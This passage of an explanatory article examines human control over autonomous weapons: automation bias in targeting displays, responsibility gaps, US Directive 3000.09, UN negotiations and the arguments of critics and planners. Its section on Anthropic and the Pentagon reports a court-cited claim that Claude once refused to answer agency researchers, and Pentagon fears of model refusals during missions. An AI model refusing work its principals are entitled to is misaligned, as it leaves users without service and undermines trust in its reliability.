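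The order in which a display ranks targets can influence a soldier's choice when there are more than the soldier has time to examine. If the software finds ten vehicles, the soldier can examine only three, and the display puts the easiest to hit at the top, the soldier will probably choose among those, even if the most dangerous vehicle is eighth. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list strong nudging, along with manipulation and brainwashing, among the influences that can stop a decision from being a person's own. Designers can't avoid ranking altogether, since even identical markers lead people to pick whichever is nearest the centre of the screen. But the soldier has more control over the decision if the display shows how it sorts the targets and lets the soldier change the order.

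Several measures might make approvals more careful. The simplest is to state how confident the software is. The West Point cadets used information of this kind, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The comparable members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate with either description, and in the nine-country survey the description of extensive testing raised the rate of switching after AI advice by less than two percentage points. Participants in both experiments received a general description of the adviser, without a confidence percentage for each target. A percentage helps only if it is accurate, meaning that the software correctly identifies about 90 of every 100 targets it marks "90%".

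A forced delay is meant to make people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with a task about the nutrients in meals. Some participants had to wait for the AI's suggestion, some had to give their own answer before seeing it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's suggestions did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best. Soldiers would have stronger reasons to dislike them, particularly with an enemy drone approaching. A delay is also pointless if the soldier can only keep looking at the same blurred picture.

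The most promising option for a headset may be to hide the label until the soldier has said what the object is. A 2025 review of research on automation bias, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the best designs make people verify the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

The evidence that adding a second approver is an effective safeguard is poor. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to miss problems that the automation had failed to report, and to follow its wrong instructions. A second person may add little because both people can overlook the same mistakes. Two people who each catch half of the mistakes let a quarter through if they judge independently, but half if they rely on the same label and miss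 the same ones. The second approver therefore needs different evidence, such as the view from another drone, and shouldn't see the first approver's answer.

Armies could test whether soldiers' approval works as a check by including known false targets in exercises and counting how many each soldier refuses, since a soldier who refuses none of them is not checking.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

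Suppose a soldier approves a marker and the drone kills a family in a farm lorry. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thought weapons with enough autonomy would make this impossible. The programmers can't predict everything the weapon will do, and may have warned its users of this. The commander who sends it out doesn't choose its targets. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines such a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

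Holding a soldier responsible for giving approval may be unfair, even though requiring that approval seems to close the responsibility gap. Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened, and the system's reputation survives. One of the paper's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with a situation they had seldom had to handle. A soldier with a few seconds to judge a small picture that the system had labelled with high confidence would be in a similar position.

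Elish's warning about where blame tends to fall doesn't excuse every operator. A soldier who had clear video of children beside the lorry and approved the strike anyway deserves blame, as does one who had time to look and didn't.

The usual reply to Sparrow is that commanders remain answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a version by the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who relied on NATO's procedures for planning attacks. Commanders who follow these procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it can be expected to act as they intend, and if they use it elsewhere, the fault is clearly theirs. On this view, they can't excuse themselves by saying the weapon was unpredictable, since someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't predict the result either but is still responsible for choosing that method.

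Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can have control from a distance and well before the strike. But they doubt present procedures are enough, because a commander has to understand the risk to accept it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would need to consider before using such a weapon. The list includes whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether anyone could switch it off in time, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A rule can make the general responsible for all this without providing the knowledge or time to assess it.

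The reply therefore works better in some cases than in others. If the officers' account of Lavender is right, there was no responsibility gap, because people in the military had measured the error rate, accepted it and decided how little checking to require. They would share responsibility with the officers who spent 20 seconds on each name. The Patriot shootings are closer to what Sparrow worried about. The knowledge that might have prevented them was divided among the engineers who wrote the software, the officers who planned the training and the crews at their screens, and no one may have had enough of it to see the danger.

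## Where states, militaries and critics say human control must remain

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war apply to them, and some armed forces have added their own rules. The best known is a Pentagon directive. Some American officers have mistakenly believed that it requires a person to approve every strike.

### What the American directive requires

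The central rule of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is that weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule dates from 2012 and remains in the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Neither version defines "appropriate levels", and Human Rights Watch and the Arms Control Association have criticized this. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government defended the flexible wording. It argued that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, even if they don't control it by hand.

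On that reading, a commander who sends drones to attack any military truck in an area may have exercised enough judgment before launch, and nobody has to be in the loop. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American defences against drones, said existing policy required a person to authorise an attack at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he is "simply wrong".

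The directive does limit what a weapon may do after launch. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, or else break off or get further instructions. A drone that has lost its link can't get instructions, so it has to break off. The controls must also show operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's. A headset that hid whether a drone would wait for approval would break this rule.

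The directive sets no minimum decision time and no maximum error rate. It calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective, and states that this doesn't mean achieving the lowest possible risk.

The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. Its policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff vote in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. They check whether the weapon is lawful, whether its design takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether testers have tried it, or plan to, against an enemy who adapts. A substantial change to the software or the list of targets requires a new review, so a drone built to attack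 tanks might need one before it can be used against trucks.

Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as nobody intends them to work autonomously in any mode.
2. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, under an operator's supervision, and that target only objects. The Phalanx gun is an example.
3. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and also target only objects.
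4. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include some jammers.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover some weapons, including munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire, and mines. An FPV drone that a pilot steers by fibre-optic cable into a truck is probably also exempt.

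The first exemption depends heavily on the word "intended". Suppose a drone needs human approval before it attacks, but someone can switch that requirement off. If the Pentagon intends to use the drone both with and without approval, it needs the review. If the Pentagon intends to keep the requirement on, the drone may not need the review, even though it already has the software to attack alone. The directive does forbid commanders to use or modify an exempt weapon in ways that would have required the review. That is a real safeguard, but it relies on orders, which commanders may have the most reason to change just when the safeguard is needed.

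Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are, because Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed (DefenseScoop, 2023). The directive also binds only the Defense Department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it doesn't cover police, border forces or the CIA, whose car park housed the crew that fired the first Predator missile in combat.

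### A rewrite under way

A Pentagon official called the January 2023 revision of the directive "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech. The next revision could go further. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered it within 90 days, by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Gallego (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the Pentagon's policy, so it had not been replaced by then.

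In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine for choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and forecasts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

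A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about future operations. But the directive doesn't require either limit.

The Pentagon is also reorganising around autonomous systems. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported that Hegseth announced the military's twelfth combatant command on 30 September. A memorandum from the same day directs officials to prepare for the command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create the command under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and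 the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported further instructions on 2 December.

The Army's own plan calls for autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by the 2028 financial year. "Autonomous" may again mean mostly that the systems can move on their own, and none of these plans specifies who approves a strike. However, a command created to field autonomous systems will have an interest in how strictly the new directive limits them.

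### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Article 36, a small British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in a critique of British government policy. The group wanted people to have such control over each attack, so careful testing and a general order to fight would not be enough. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, began work the same year. Governments started discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014 and gave the subject to a group of experts that first met in 2017.

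"Meaningful human control" resembles the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the two can lead to different results. A soldier who chooses an area and a class of target has exercised judgment, even if he then stops watching the drones. To have control, he would need to know roughly what the drones were about to do and be able to stop them. "Meaningful" also implies a minimum level of human involvement, while "appropriate" could allow very little in some situations. For this reason, critics favor "meaningful human control" over the Pentagon's preferred wording.

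Many governments now support a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they disagree about what to ban. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people, and to restrict all others. In 2023 the United States and six allies proposed a narrower ban on weapons that could never comply with the existing laws of war. The ICRC's ban would cover a drone that hunts enemy soldiers even if it never mistook a civilian for one, but the narrower ban would not.

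The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions show how much support there is, but they can't create a treaty. The first passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In 2025 the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States switched from supporting the resolution to opposing it. In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members (about 84%) backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

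Such majorities count for much less under the weapons convention, because its 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026, its experts agreed on a definition and other elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then asked the convention's review conference to open negotiations on a binding one. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

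The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and finished in the early hours of the 21st, after negotiating all night. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

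Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused governments of putting off the decision. The new mandate is an advance because governments have agreed to write an instrument instead of only discussing one. But the states that blocked a binding treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

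### What the governments want

The United States and Russia both oppose new binding rules, but the United States has been more willing to propose other kinds. Russia has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough. The United States helped write the narrow proposal of 2023 and accepts in its own directive that autonomous weapons need special review. It mainly opposes a treaty that would limit weapons it considers lawful.

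China says it supports a ban, but its definition would exclude most weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, works without human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways people don't expect. If a weapon needs all five features to qualify, a recall button would be enough to exempt it. The Harpy, which attacks only radars, would also be exempt. China abstained in the General Assembly's 2023 vote on autonomous weapons.

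Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were prepared to accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), which cited The Guardian. This is surprising because Ukraine trains targeting software on battlefield video and is fighting an enemy that opposes the treaty. Ukraine may expect any protocol to permit terminal guidance and interceptors, the kinds of autonomy it needs most.

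Governments that want a treaty could avoid needing Russian or American consent by negotiating one outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. However, the treaty would not bind countries that stayed out, which would probably include those with the most advanced weapons. Supporters reply that the mine treaty discouraged the use and sale of mines even by some countries that never joined. Such limits can still fail, since Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty after Russia invaded Ukraine.

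### The critics' case

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never hit the wrong person. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots argue that a machine that kills people by matching them to a pattern violates the victims' dignity, because no one has recognised them as human beings and decided that killing them is justified. The usual objection is that an artillery shell can't recognise people either, but whoever chose where to fire the shell could have taken account of who was there.

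The dignity argument can also apply to human decisions. If Israeli officers really approved names from Lavender's list after 20 seconds, they gave the people on it hardly more consideration than software would have. The argument is less clear when the target is an object. A drone that targets military trucks identifies them by shape, but the explosion also kills the driver.

The critics' legal argument concerns three duties that Anews lists. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. Software may become good at recognising tanks, which would help with the first duty. The second is harder, because an attacker must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The advantage of destroying one truck depends on the commander's plan and on what has happened since the drone took off. A commander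 can do some of this weighing in advance for an empty desert, but not for a town where people move around all day.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives an example in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountainside in Afghanistan when a girl of about five or six walked around them with some goats. They realised she was reporting their position to the Taliban. Scharre thinks the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, since she was taking part in the fighting, but none of them considered it. A robot that followed only the law might have fired. A programmer could add a rule against shooting children, but would have to anticipate the situation, and the software would have to recognise a child.

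Critics also fear that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war before anyone could stop them. Scharre compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices sharply down and back up within about half an hour. No authority can halt a battle between two armies the way an exchange can suspend trading. If one side's drones mistook a patrol for an attack and fired, the other side's might respond within seconds. No such exchange of fire is on public record, so the risk is hard to estimate. A person in the loop would slow the response, provided they did more than approve whatever the software proposed.

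Another worry is that leaders will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. This applies to every remote weapon, including the Predator and a drone that a soldier directs through a headset. Autonomy would add to the problem because governments would no longer need one pilot per drone, a requirement that now limits how many drones they can use at once. But the argument treats the danger to a country's own soldiers as a useful restraint, and few governments would accept that as a reason to keep soldiers in danger.

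The UN human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals could get hold of autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty could make such weapons rarer by discouraging companies from making and exporting them. But much of the necessary hardware and software also has civilian uses, and a treaty would not stop a criminal from combining a cheap drone with recognition software.

### The planners' case

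Military planners mainly argue that human approval is too slow. Suppose 40 drones attack a base and all come within range over 20 seconds. An operator who needs two seconds to approve each shot can stop only ten of them, so requiring approval will probably get people killed. But the directive already exempts supervised weapons of this kind from senior review if they target only objects, and the ICRC would restrict but not ban them. The argument doesn't justify a drone that hunts trucks behind enemy lines, where a few seconds seldom matter.

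Jamming is a better reason to let attacking drones choose targets, because nobody can approve a strike over a jammed link. Scharre thinks people and machines usually work best together, but he recognises that they can't when communications fail. Terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables don't help if the target is far away and the enemy jams the drone before anyone has seen what it is attacking. An army that still requires human approval has to accept that some drones will return or crash without attacking.

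Planners also want to lose fewer of their own people. Remote control already provides much of that benefit, as the Ukrainian attack with ground robots and drones near Lyptsi showed. But FPV pilots work close to the front, and Russian forces hunt them. Autonomy would make crews safer by letting them launch their drones and leave instead of steering through goggles until impact. Critics who ignore this advantage are asking drone crews to take a risk for the sake of people on the other side. However, soldiers already accept such risks when they hold fire to check a target, so the added safety doesn't by itself justify giving up human control.

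The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot has no fear or desire for revenge, and doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself. He cites a survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check every attack against the laws of war and the army's own rules before the weapon could fire. He has also supported a moratorium on such machines until they can meet the standard.

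Arkin's comparison is fair, because critics shouldn't measure machines against a perfect soldier. But the governor can apply its rules only to the information it receives. If the recognition software labels a farmer's lorry "military truck", the governor will apply the rules for military vehicles to a civilian one. The benefit of not needing to shoot first comes from distance rather than autonomy, since a person watching through a drone's camera isn't in danger from the target either, and can wait, look again or ask someone else. The best test of Arkin's claim would therefore compare an autonomous drone with a well-trained remote operator instead of a frightened soldier at a checkpoint.

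The planners' last argument is that rivals won't wait. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that some American defence leaders have said the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The same reasoning can support a treaty, since each country would have less reason to build them if it trusted the others not to. But that trust is hard to establish when human approval may be only a software setting.

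Scharre thinks a ban is more likely to hold if it is simple, the weapon seems horrible, and armies don't think they badly need the weapon. A ban on weapons that hunt people fits these conditions better than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because it would be easier to explain and armies could keep their missile defences. Inspectors would still struggle to verify compliance, because a camera system that can recognise a truck can usually be trained to recognise a person.

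### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 a dispute over the same limits broke out between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The armed forces were already using Anthropic's model Claude, and the Pentagon wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use but that a supplier could not decide which lawful operations to allow.

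President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded the company from the Pentagon's supply chain under two separate laws. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California ruled the exclusion under one law illegal. But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

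The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The first law requires the supplier to have a bad motive, and neither court found one. The appeals court decided that the second law requires only a reasonable fear of risk. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation because it would break the terms of use. The Pentagon argued that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

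The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

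Anthropic and the Pentagon were both worried about reliability. Anthropic feared that a weapon running on its model would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon feared that the model would refuse to help attack a valid target. An army needs to know before a battle what its software will refuse to do, but it can plan around a restriction announced in advance, or buy from another supplier, more easily than it can plan around an unexpected error.

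The courts did not decide whether an AI model should control a weapon, and the dispute matters little for the small recognition programs that guide FPV drones. It matters more for headsets like the one Anduril describes, in which a language model turns a soldier's words into orders for drones. A supplier's restrictions could keep a person in the loop there even where the directive does not. But those restrictions would last only as long as the supplier wanted them and the army had no alternative, and the Pentagon has other suppliers.

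### The five strikes under each set of rules

The table shows what each set of rules would allow in the earlier example of the enemy truck behind the hill. It uses the 2023 version of the directive, and the answers are interpretations of the rules. The ordinary laws of war apply in every case. The UN column lists few limits because governments have agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon but not on binding rules for using one.

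| Version | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC position | UN text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A pilot steers to impact | Probably outside the directive, as a munition guided by hand | No special limits | Outside the definition |
| 2. The drone finishes alone after the link fails | Allowed without senior review if the marked truck is the only likely target | No special limits if it hits the marked truck | Outside the definition, but states disagree about long delays |
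| 3. Software proposes and a soldier approves | Allowed without senior review, unless the Pentagon also intends to use it without approvals | No special limits, if the soldier really chooses the target | Outside the definition, unless the drone can also strike without approval |
| 4. An agent runs the search and a soldier approves each strike | Probably allowed without senior review; the agent itself may fall outside the directive | Probably no special limits, if the soldier really chooses each target | Unclear |
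| 5. A soldier sets an area, a time and a class of target | Allowed after two senior reviews, or with a waiver | Allowed against army trucks within strict limits; banned if its effects are unpredictable or it targets people | Inside the definition; states have until 2028 to agree on bans and limits |
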